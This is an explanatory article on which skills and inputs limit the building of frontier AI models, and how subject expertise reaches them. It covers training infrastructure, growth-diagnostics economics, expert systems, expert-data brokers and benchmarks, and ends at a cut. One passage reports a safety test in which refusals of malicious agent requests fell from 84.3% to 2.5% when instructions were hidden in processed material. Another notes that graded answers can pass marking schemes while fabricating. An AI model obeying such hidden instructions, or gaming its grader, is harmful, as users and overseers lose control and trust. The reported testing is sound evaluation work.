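# Programming, physics and chip design: which expertise limits the building of advanced AI, and how many people have it

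## What it takes to build a frontier AI system, and what a binding constraint is

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which learn from enormous collections of text, code and images and can then write, program, answer scientific questions or operate a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time. Several of the companies are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some definitions of AGI count only work that somebody would pay for, and others add physical tasks.

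People disagree about whose expertise is most needed to build a frontier AI system. Programmers write the software, but the methods come from researchers, many of them trained in physics or mathematics. The chips are made in some of the world's most complex factories, and a model meant to master law or chemistry needs a source of knowledge in those fields. There may also be enough skilled people but too few machines.

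Nobody has yet built a system that the whole field accepts as AGI, so there is no record of who built one or what skills they needed. The closest evidence is the work behind existing frontier models, which the companies pursuing AGI are extending. Relying on this evidence assumes that AGI will come from the same kind of work. If AGI needs a quite different method, the useful skills could change, and today's hiring would be a poor guide to them.

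### From chips to release

Leading developers publish little about how they work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, says public knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate their most advanced models is limited. One exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the Institute of Foundation Models, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents six language models and releases their training data, code and logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Compared with four other open models of its time, it ranks first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work (using tools over many steps), but it is weaker on expert-level science.

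Six kinds of expertise go into a model of this sort.

| Kind of expertise | What these people do |
| --- | --- |
| Chip design and manufacture | Design AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks, and run the factories that make them |
| Ordinary programming | Write the software that stores data, starts jobs, recovers from crashes and turns a model into a product |
| Performance engineering | Get the most useful work out of given chips, sometimes by writing kernels, small programs that carry out one operation directly on an accelerator |
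| Machine learning research | Design the network, decide how it learns, and run experiments to find out what works |
| Physics and mathematics | Supply the linear algebra, probability and optimization theory behind the training methods, and the device physics behind the chips |
| Subject knowledge | Write, choose and check the material and the exercises in law, medicine, programming or any other field the model is to master |

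The K2 team trained its models on the H200, an accelerator designed by the American company Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so the team needed no chip designers of its own. Some developers do need them. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 vacancies in OpenAI's chip programme, about 3% of its open positions, and none at Anthropic, which was not developing a chip (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, 2026).

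One accelerator has far too little memory for the job. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, while the finished weights of the 375-billion-parameter model take up 758 gigabytes, and training adds working figures that need memory too. So the K2 team used servers with eight H200s each, connected by a fast network. The chips in a single server can draw 5.6 kilowatts. Leading companies use tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At that scale, the data centre is an engineering project in itself. Anthropic's vacancies in March 2026 included a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms' cooling designs and three legal posts for negotiating data-centre contracts. People in the field call this computing power compute, and measure it in arithmetic operations or, more loosely, in chips.

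The next task is performance engineering, which here means spreading one model over many chips. The K2 engineers cut each layer of the network into slices and kept all of a layer's slices within one server, because the chips must swap results inside every layer and only the links within a server are fast enough. Different servers worked on different portions of the data. Training also takes a good deal of ordinary programming, such as software that saves a copy of the model every 250 steps and restarts the run after a hardware fault.

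Preparing the data takes at least as many people as the engineering does. The model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in its first stage of training, and the K2 team's pre-training data include about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which are text generated by software. *K2-Horizon* lists 30 core contributors who worked on data for the later stages of training and 13 who worked on machine learning and infrastructure for the first stage, though many names appear on several lists. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a South Korean team, credits 18 people with model engineering, 20 with data engineering, two with computing infrastructure and three with business and compliance.

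Pre-training, the first and largest stage, consists of one exercise repeated on a vast scale. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. A full run costs too much to repeat, so researchers settle its main choices on small models. One such choice is the learning rate η, which governs how large each adjustment is. The K2 team found that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of the number N of parameters in use:

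η ∝ N^(−1/2)

A model with four times as many active parameters therefore gets about half the learning rate. The team also tested how much text to process between adjustments. It first planned to use about 67 million tokens, close to the 63 million of an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, but smaller batches did better in small trials, so it used about 34 million. The gain on text outside the training data was slight, and at one of the three sizes it disappeared. Much machine learning research similarly requires people to make decisions based on small experiments with noisy results.

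People watch the training run once it starts. At one point the model's error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software restarted from the last saved copy, but the error kept jumping at nearly the same step. The run got past that point only after restarting from a copy some 3,500 steps older. A little later, the software restarted from one saved copy more than forty times without getting past the problem. The designers allowed these repeated restarts on purpose, because repeated failure at one step is a sign that the saved copy is suspect. An engineer then decides how far to go back. The team went back to an older copy in this way 40 times during pre-training.

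The K2 team next trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, lengthening the passages from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. Then they began post-training, which shapes a model for particular uses. They trained separate copies of the model in five areas: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including knowing when not to answer). Each copy attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and training strengthened whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the copies, which took a few minutes, and finished by training the merged model on worked examples aimed at its remaining weaknesses. Subject knowledge matters most during post-training, because the quality of the scores depends on how well the tasks and checks are designed.

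Testing runs alongside all of this and intensifies before release. When the K2 team tested its model as an agent, the model fully refused 84.3% of plainly malicious requests in one broad category. Full refusals fell to 2.5% when the harmful instruction was hidden in material the model was processing. The team concluded that the model should act only with restricted powers and with a human approving consequential steps. The team did not test for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which would have required specialists in those fields.

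To release a model, a company again needs programmers, to make it cheap to run and to build a product around it, and then salespeople. Denain and Hutcheson found that in March 2026 sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and 28% of OpenAI's, while research accounted for 12% and 7%. Vacancies don't show the makeup of existing staff, and a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Still, most of the people a frontier company is trying to hire at a given moment may not be the ones who set the pace of its research.

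### What it means for an input to bind

Building a frontier AI system requires programming, physics and chip design, so the fact that a skill is necessary doesn't show that it limits progress. Economists call an input the binding constraint when more of it would speed up progress most, while more of the others would help little.

Suppose a laboratory improves its models by running experiments. Each experiment takes one week of a researcher's time, half a week of a performance engineer's time, and 100 accelerators for a week. The laboratory has 30 researchers, 20 engineers and 2,000 accelerators. In a week it can run

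min(30 ÷ 1, 20 ÷ 0.5, 2,000 ÷ 100) = min(30, 40, 20) = 20 experiments.

Accelerators are the binding constraint here. The laboratory would still run 20 experiments if it doubled its researchers to 60, but 500 more accelerators would let it run 25. With 3,000 accelerators it would run 30. Beyond that point, the number of researchers becomes the binding constraint, and any further accelerators would go unused.

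This laboratory is short of chips, but its engineers can relieve the shortage. Twenty experiments occupy only ten of them. If the other ten rewrite the training program so that an experiment needs 80 accelerators instead of 100, the same 2,000 chips can support 25 experiments. Compute can also replace labour, as when an AI system takes over part of a researcher's job. A constraint is less severe when other inputs can easily replace the scarce one, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. A shortage of chips may also result from a shortage of people, if chipmakers cannot find enough engineers.

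"Machines" is sometimes too coarse a category, because a laboratory could have plenty of compute for one purpose and too little for another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback by which AI systems speed up AI research. It lists five inputs that could limit this feedback: human labour, data, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI systems that help with research, and compute for training the next model.

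The idea of looking for the binding constraint comes from development economics. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argued against the long lists of reforms that advisers used to give poor countries. It assigned each distortion in an economy a number, λ, for the welfare gained by reducing that distortion slightly, ignoring side effects, and advised governments to start where λ was largest. The largest distortion need not have the largest λ. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if its firms have nothing worth investing in. In the laboratory example, one more accelerator adds a hundredth of an experiment a week, and one more researcher adds nothing, however few researchers there are.

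Brazil and El Salvador were their main cases. Both countries saved little and had poorly educated workforces, so simply counting what they lacked would have given the same diagnosis for both. But Brazil's real overnight interest rate was over 30% in 1998, and its few educated workers earned some of the highest returns to schooling in Latin America. El Salvador had among the lowest interest rates in the region and below-average returns to schooling. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was holding Brazil back, and perhaps a lack of education as well, while El Salvador was short of worthwhile investments. Similarly, the fact that few people have a skill does not show that their scarcity is limiting progress in AI.

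### Four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned growth diagnostics into a working method, with four tests for whether an input is a binding constraint. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) adapted the tests to skills, which bind only when they are scarcer than the inputs they are used with. For AI, the tests have to cover people and compute together.

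| Test | Sign that a skill binds | Sign that compute binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input is dear | Pay for the skill rises far above pay for comparable work | Accelerators stay expensive to buy or rent even as supply grows |
| More of it raises output | Laboratories progress faster after hiring people who have it | Laboratories progress faster after a new data centre opens |
| People go to lengths to do without it | Companies retrain outsiders or hand the work to AI systems | Engineers rework software to get by on fewer chips |
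| Those who need little of it do well | Small teams with many chips flourish | Teams with few chips and frugal methods flourish |

No single test is conclusive. Santos and Hani, for example, consider pay together with unemployment. High graduate pay with very low unemployment suggests a shortage of graduates. If pay is high but many graduates are unemployed, their training may be poor, or skilled people may be in the wrong places. The second test is difficult to apply in AI because the big laboratories tend to hire people and buy chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the results.

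Hausmann illustrated the fourth test with the Sahara, where camels thrive but hippopotamuses are scarce. Hippopotamuses need the most water, so water probably limits animal life there. His co-author Rodrik therefore doubted surveys that ask successful firms about their problems, since those firms are the camels. Hahn, in a World Bank blog post titled *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, objected that a camel in a desert would still worry about water. He suggested separating the constraints that slow existing firms from those that keep new firms from appearing. These may well differ in AI, where a company with a hundred thousand accelerators and a newcomer with none can both truthfully report a shortage, but of different things.

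## How subject experts' knowledge gets into AI systems

The people who build an AI system usually know less law, medicine or chemistry than they want to put into it, so they have to get that knowledge from other people or their writing. In the 1970s and 1980s, builders mostly interviewed specialists and turned the answers into rules.

### Interviewing the specialist

People called the resulting programs expert systems. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on serious infections. A team at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s and kept its medical knowledge in if-then rules, separate from the code that applied them. In an example from 1974, a user enters the rule that an organism is probably a *Bacteroides* bacterium if it is rod-shaped and gram-negative (the result of a standard stain), lives without oxygen, came from the patient's blood and seems to have entered through the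 gut. The program prompts the user to rate the rule's certainty from 1 to 10, and the user enters 9. It then prints the rule back with a certainty of 0.9 for the user to approve. This was rule 200, and MYCIN eventually had several hundred.

A knowledge engineer, who knew the program but not the medicine, was the intermediary between the specialist and the machine. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the Stanford work, describes the cycle they followed. The specialist told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes, reran old cases, and consulted the specialist again if any now came out wrong. Then the specialist tried new cases until one failed, and the cycle began again. It ended when the program had handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble.

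Getting rules from specialists was slow. The team had hoped that a specialist could write a new rule without looking at the others, but some needed to see similar rules before they could put a number on their certainty. They sometimes had to learn how the program would use a rule, too. The team built another program, TEIRESIAS, to help specialists enter and correct rules themselves, but the infectious-disease specialists never routinely used all of it.

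The Stanford group had called this transfer of knowledge a bottleneck since 1970, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of its leaders, made the term famous. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) explained that the transfer was so hard because much of what experts know is good guesses and good practice, and they cannot explain how they perform because they know more than they realize. An engineer could still draw this knowledge out by working through many specific cases with them.

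In a narrow field, engineers could capture an expert's knowledge quickly. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests, needed only 55 rules, which no medical textbook of the time recorded. Feigenbaum's colleagues extracted them from 100 cases in under 50 hours with one lung specialist. On 150 other cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match counted. For the reasoning program, the engineers reused MYCIN with its rules about infections removed. So by 1977 engineers could build such a system without mastering its subject, though they still needed long conversations with an expert.

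Keeping the rules up to date later became the larger problem. XCON, also called R1, checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worked out how the parts should fit together. A typical order had about 90 components, according to *The Formative Years* by McDermott, who wrote the program. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to a university lecture page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, found that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The program was also becoming harder to change. DEC began writing a successor in a new language.

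### Learning overtakes hand-written rules

The alternative was to let a program find the patterns itself. In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, and estimated the probabilities from recordings. Sutton (2019) recounts in *The Bitter Lesson* that the statistical methods won.

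At IBM, Frederick Jelinek's group was working along similar lines. Given a recording A, its recognizer searched for the sequence of words W that makes this product largest:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that a person saying W would produce those sounds. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which the group estimated mainly by counting how often words follow one another in a large body of text, so nobody had to write down the grammar of English. Jelinek reportedly said that the recognizer got better every time he fired a linguist, though accounts of the wording vary. The system still needed some linguistic knowledge, in the form of a pronunciation dictionary.

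Chess and Go followed the same course. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching more than 100 million positions a second, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Deep Blue also relied on chess knowledge. A grandmaster helped its makers, and it scored positions using some 8,000 features. In Go, DeepMind's first champion program, AlphaGo, began by imitating human games. But its successor in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself. It won by 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

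Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), drew a general lesson from this history. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but the amount available looks fixed over the few years of a research project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But it also complicates the program, which makes it harder to take advantage of much more computation later. Progress levels off, and a general method overtakes it. Sutton names two general methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, search and learning. He concludes that people should build in only the methods a program needs to discover things, because the world is too complicated to describe by hand.

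In 1977, Feigenbaum had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a program's performance came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from the power of its reasoning method. Sutton's cases are strong evidence against this, but they involve tasks with a clear measure of success, which much professional work, such as drafting a merger agreement, lacks. A game of Go has a winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from every result, and a speech recognizer can compare its output with a transcript.

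The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had only moved to a different place. The best image-labelling networks of the time owed much of their success to convolution, a design that people had based on the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Nobody had built in the way people see a stable colour under changing light, so one network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. The usual remedy was to collect more labelled pictures. Brooks counted this as building in knowledge too, because people have to make the training set and encode in the labels what the system should learn. He also thought the approach would use too much money and electricity to be sustainable.

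His forecast about cost has held up poorly, as companies have gone on to pay for far larger training runs. His example of convolution is also weaker now, because from 2020 researchers trained image networks without it that did as well or better, given enough pictures. But he was right that the human work had moved, and it had moved to different people. Designing a network takes a machine learning researcher, while almost anybody can label a stop sign, though labelling a chest X-ray takes a radiologist.

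### Protein folding as a test

Protein folding is a harder test than a board game because biologists already had a great deal of knowledge that a program could use. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its builders knew the subject. John Jumper, who led the team, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, and the team built a good deal of biology and geometry into the network. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the method to DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and ions, and dropped some of that built-in knowledge.

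| Knowledge | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related proteins in other species show which parts of the chain evolve together, and so probably touch | Central: 48 blocks of the network process these comparisons | Kept, but only four simpler blocks process them |
| Distances between any three points must be consistent | Built into the network | Kept |
| A protein is a chain of rigid units with rotating side groups | The network predicts each unit's position and angles | Dropped: the network predicts where each atom lies |
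| Turning a molecule around does not change its shape | Built into the part that produces the structure | Dropped: training shows molecules in random orientations |
| Bonds have known lengths, and atoms cannot overlap | Training penalizes violations | No such penalty in training, though checks help to rank the finished predictions |

Much of this fits Sutton's account. Describing molecules by their amino acids was a good shortcut for proteins, but it made it harder for the program to handle molecules without amino acids. A more general method replaced it and was more accurate on most kinds of molecular combination.

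Because of the replacement, however, AlphaFold 3 sometimes produced the mirror image of a molecule's real form and tended to invent neat structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The team reduced the second fault by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data. Knowledge that had been removed from the design thus returned through the training examples, as Brooks described. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 also both learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. It held about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold 2 was trained. The builders of AlphaFold 3 needed less theory of proteins than before, but they still needed just as many measurements.

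The combination of skills needed to build AlphaFold 2 also existed outside the company that made it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing the system within seven months, working from limited public information.

### From a lawyer's task to a training signal

Language models get most of their subject knowledge from pre-training on textbooks, court judgments and articles written for human readers. Such text seldom shows how a professional completes a whole task or how a colleague would judge the result. AI companies first tried to fill this gap by paying people to write sample replies and grade the model's own. A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, reports that this produced chatbots that sounded clever but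 were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. There is no such test for financial analysis or advertising copy, so the companies began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

A Chinese version of the same feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows an unemployed copywriter it calls Katya through the process. An AI developer commissions data from a broker called Mercor. After an automated interview about her CV, Katya signs a contract, agrees to a background check and installs monitoring software. She joins several hundred people on a project whose managers refer to the developer only as "the client". Each person writes a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. A task takes hours, and other workers review it before it goes to the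 client.

A simplified example shows what can happen next. Suppose a lawyer has written a task about a tenant who wants to end her lease early. An answer earns 4 points for finding the clause that allows it, 4 for the correct last date for giving notice, and 2 for adding that the notice must be in writing. It loses 3 points if it cites a law that does not exist. The model in training writes four answers, and a second model marks them against the list:

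| Answer | Points | Difference from the average of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything right | 10 | +3 |
| Leaves out that notice must be in writing | 8 | +1 |
| Everything right, but cites an invented law | 7 | 0 |
| No date, and cites an invented law | 3 | −4 |

In one common method, the training program then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the first two become more likely and answers like the last become less likely. MYCIN's specialists had to put their reasoning into rules, but this lawyer only has to say what a good result contains, without explaining how to read a lease. The model finds a way to produce that result by trial and error. Each hour of the lawyer's work also supports more training, because the model can attempt the task many times without anybody reading the attempts.

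Marking schemes like these are used for testing as well as training. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing them to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors help create the tasks and marking schemes used in its index of AI performance in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking.

To learn work that runs over many steps, a model needs a place to practise as well as a question and a marking scheme. Developers call this place a training environment. It might be a copy of an accounting program filled with invented invoices, where software can check whether the books balance at the end. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications as training environments.

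The laboratories also build environments themselves. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic advertising jobs on a team that builds environments and manages outside suppliers, and on another that makes highly realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI was looking for researchers to develop training with simulators, self-play and machine-made feedback, which would need less from human experts. Elon Musk's xAI had 27 vacancies for work on human data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated posts for human labellers. Denain and Hutcheson suggest that such companies outsource the work or hire for it less visibly, so a laboratory's own vacancies understate how much expertise it buys.

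### How many experts, and at what price

Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Mercor, the broker he runs, has more than five million experts in its network. Its competitor Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI advertises the kind of people it has, including Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. The same person can sign up with several brokers, so adding these totals could count some people more than once.

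Far fewer people are at work at any one time. Mercor told The Verge that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. On its website, Mercor reports paying out $4 million a day, at an average of more than $95 an hour. That implies at most about 295,000 hours of work a week, which is ten hours per professional, or the equivalent of some 7,400 full-time jobs. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different dates, but it suggests that what one veteran called the largest harvest of expertise in the industry's history took up about as much professional time at Mercor as a large hospital does.

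The business is growing quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models, and paid roughly two thirds of the total to contractors, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. *Mercor*, a profile by the analyst firm Sacra, estimates that the company's revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, four times the rate at the end of 2025.

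Recruiters were then advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The rate for lawyers may reflect what they normally charge more than a shortage of lawyers willing to do this work. The copywriting job that attracted Katya started at $45 an hour. Her project stopped without warning two days after she began, and the managers later cancelled it. Companies that are afraid of losing workers do not usually treat them this way. Many recruits are educated people who cannot find enough other work. The Verge describes hiring as the weakest in decades, apart from the 2008 crash and the pandemic.

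### GDPval: a test made from professionals' work

OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, documents a collection of expert-written tasks in unusual detail. The collection is meant to measure how well models do the work that people are paid for. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mainly on a computer (at least 60% digital tasks). The resulting 44 occupations, from lawyers to audio technicians, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

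They then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task came from the expert's own work and consisted of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a design file. A task took an expert seven hours on average, and some took weeks. The final collection had 1,320 tasks, each of which had gone through at least three human reviews, and five on average.

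Doing all the tasks once would take about 9,200 hours, or between four and five years of one person's working time, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Marking the models' work can take longer than doing the tasks. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with the human expert's without being told which was which, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. With three attempts at each task and three graders for each attempt, one model required 1,980 comparisons. Judging a single model therefore took more than 1,980 hours, while doing the 220 tasks, at about seven hours each, would have taken about 1,540.

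However, expert-written tasks do remain useful over time. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* was still ranking new models in late November 2026 with tasks that OpenAI had collected more than a year earlier. It compared the models with one another, not with people.

### Does expertise limit progress?

Mercor, which sells human expertise, says that this expertise, rather than compute, is the bottleneck in automating the economy. The company's own growth weakens that claim, because a supply that can grow about fourfold in ten months does not limit buyers much, at least in the professions they have bought from so far.

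Public benchmarks barely cover many professions. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 public benchmarks to official lists of American jobs and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and nine of 62 in education and libraries. The map leaves out the private data that laboratories train on. It also doesn't show whether the gaps exist because few experts are willing to teach AI systems or because there is little interest in paying them.

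Instead of buying more expertise, a company can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. This gives it secondhand what another company paid experts to provide. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute. It notes that about four billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in pre-training, were enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of one Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. But distillation mainly helps a developer catch up, because the company with the best model has no stronger model to copy.

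Expertise is hardest to replace where answers are hard to check. In GDPval, two professionals comparing the same pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. If one piece really is better and each grader independently picks it with probability p, two graders agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.71 gives p ≈ 0.82, so a single verdict would be wrong nearly one time in five, and a majority of three about one time in twelve. A company can get more reliable verdicts by paying for more opinions if graders disagree only because they make mistakes. But if the profession has no settled standard, extra graders will only show more precisely how much professionals disagree.

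A marking scheme can also miss what its author did not think to mention. In a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, an answer can meet every listed criterion and still contain a serious fabrication, so Artificial Analysis checks each answer against the source documents and gives no credit to those that fail. This is a milder form of Feigenbaum's problem. Experts who know more than they can say will leave gaps in a list of criteria, as they did in a set of rules. GDPval avoids much of this problem by excluding tasks that depend heavily on dealing with other people or on tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing.

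In mathematics, by contrast, computers can already check many results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 released 722 manuscripts of results. Many of the proofs have versions that a program can check line by line. Experts have to review and correct the others, and that work is now scarcer than the results.

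DeBardeleben expects the same in any science where machine reasoning becomes plentiful. He accepts that capable AI systems will also make checking easier when it consists of more reasoning, but not when it needs a measurement nobody has made. For example, a chemist can write a careful marking scheme for the design of a new catalyst, and a model can learn to score full marks on it. Somebody will still have to make the catalyst and test it to find out whether it works, and the shortage may then be of laboratory time rather than chemists.

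## Programming: from ordinary software to training on thousands of chips

A lawyer's marking scheme or a chemist's measurements reach a model only through software. The programmers who write that software do three rather different jobs.

General software engineers do ordinary programming, such as the K2 team's recovery software, and performance engineers fit the work to the chips. Research engineers turn an idea into an experiment that tests it. If a colleague thinks a new rule for adjusting the weights will help, a research engineer adds it to the training program and trains small models with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

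| Skill | What it produces | How it typically fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General software engineering | Data stores, job schedulers, recovery tools, products | A crash, a full disk or a timeout, usually with an error message |
| Research engineering | A fair comparison between two ways of training | The program runs and prints a plausible result, but the comparison is unfair, for example because test questions got into the training data |
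| Performance engineering | The same result in less time or memory | The chips sit idle, or the faster program rounds its numbers too coarsely |

Faults that come with an error message are the easiest to diagnose. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed three months of training interruptions at the Chinese company behind TikTok. About seven in ten came with a clear sign of what was wrong, and finding the source took between two and fifteen minutes. More than one in ten gave no such sign. Engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one stalled job by hand, and more than eight hours of testing to find machines that occasionally computed wrong numbers. In the remaining 17%, engineers had deliberately stopped a run to change its code or data.

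Research engineers can catch more silent mistakes by making runs exactly repeatable. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and thousands of processors rarely finish in the same order twice. For its V4 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote kernels that always add in a fixed order, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This makes it easier to trace the cause if the error jumps during a run. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind a run by a few steps and check that the error follows exactly the same curve as before.

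### Splitting one model over thousands of chips

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's training system at length. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, far too many for one chip, and Meta trained it on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Engineers divide such a model and the work of training it in four main ways.

| Method | What each chip gets | What the chips exchange |
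| --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | Its own share of the text, with other chips training copies of the model on the rest | Corrections to the weights, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, inside every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few whole layers | The output of one group of layers, which is the input to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the small networks, called experts, that make up a layer | The tokens each expert has to process, and the results |

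Expert parallelism applies to a design called mixture-of-experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a routing program sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

Llama 3 was not a mixture-of-experts model, so Meta combined the other three methods. Eight chips in one server shared each layer, 16 such groups formed a pipeline holding one copy of the model, and 128 pipelines worked on different text. This used 16,384 chips in total (8 × 16 × 128). For the final training on very long passages, Meta also divided each passage among 16 groups and reduced the number of copies to eight.

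Engineers have to fit this plan to the network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta cluster in which a message takes seven times as long between racks in the same zone as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings. Chips that share a layer therefore have to be close together, as in the K2 team's servers, but copies of the model can be in different buildings.

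Pipelines have a cost of their own, because the last group of layers has nothing to do until the first text reaches it. If a pipeline has P stages and works through M small batches, its idle time as a share of its working time is

(P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

where V is the number of separate blocks of layers that each chip handles. With 16 stages, 32 small batches and one block per chip, the idle time is 15/32, or 47% of the working time. Giving each chip four shorter blocks reduces it to 12%, at the price of more messages. Meta's engineers used this method and also took one layer away from each end of the pipeline, where chips had extra work to do.

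### When one chip fails

In ordinary training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one failed chip stops the whole run. The software then has to detect the fault, find the machine responsible, bring in a spare and reconnect the chips before the run can restart from a saved copy.

Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of these, and software bugs caused about 13%. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant work by engineers.

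More recent runs have lost less time. ByteDance reached 97% useful time in a three-month run on 9,600 chips, and Meta reached 95–97% on about 32,000. But restarting after each failure loses much more time at 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a chip or server fails every 18 minutes at that scale, and found that a restart takes up to 10 minutes. Reconnecting the chips alone takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. This can leave as little as eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

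They restart only the copy of the model that contains the fault, which occupies a few thousand chips, while the other copies keep training. The returning copy fetches the current weights from the others while they train for one more step. It contributes a correction of zero to that step and then applies the others' combined correction, so every copy ends up with the same weights. On 98,000 chips, this cut each stall from 10 minutes to three and raised useful time to 80%. The team tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 chips and found no significant harm.

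Some of the hardest faults corrupt the numbers without stopping the run. Meta had 37 interruptions from such faults on 32,000 chips. Engineers traced them to seven machines in investigations that lasted several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

### Why chips wait for memory

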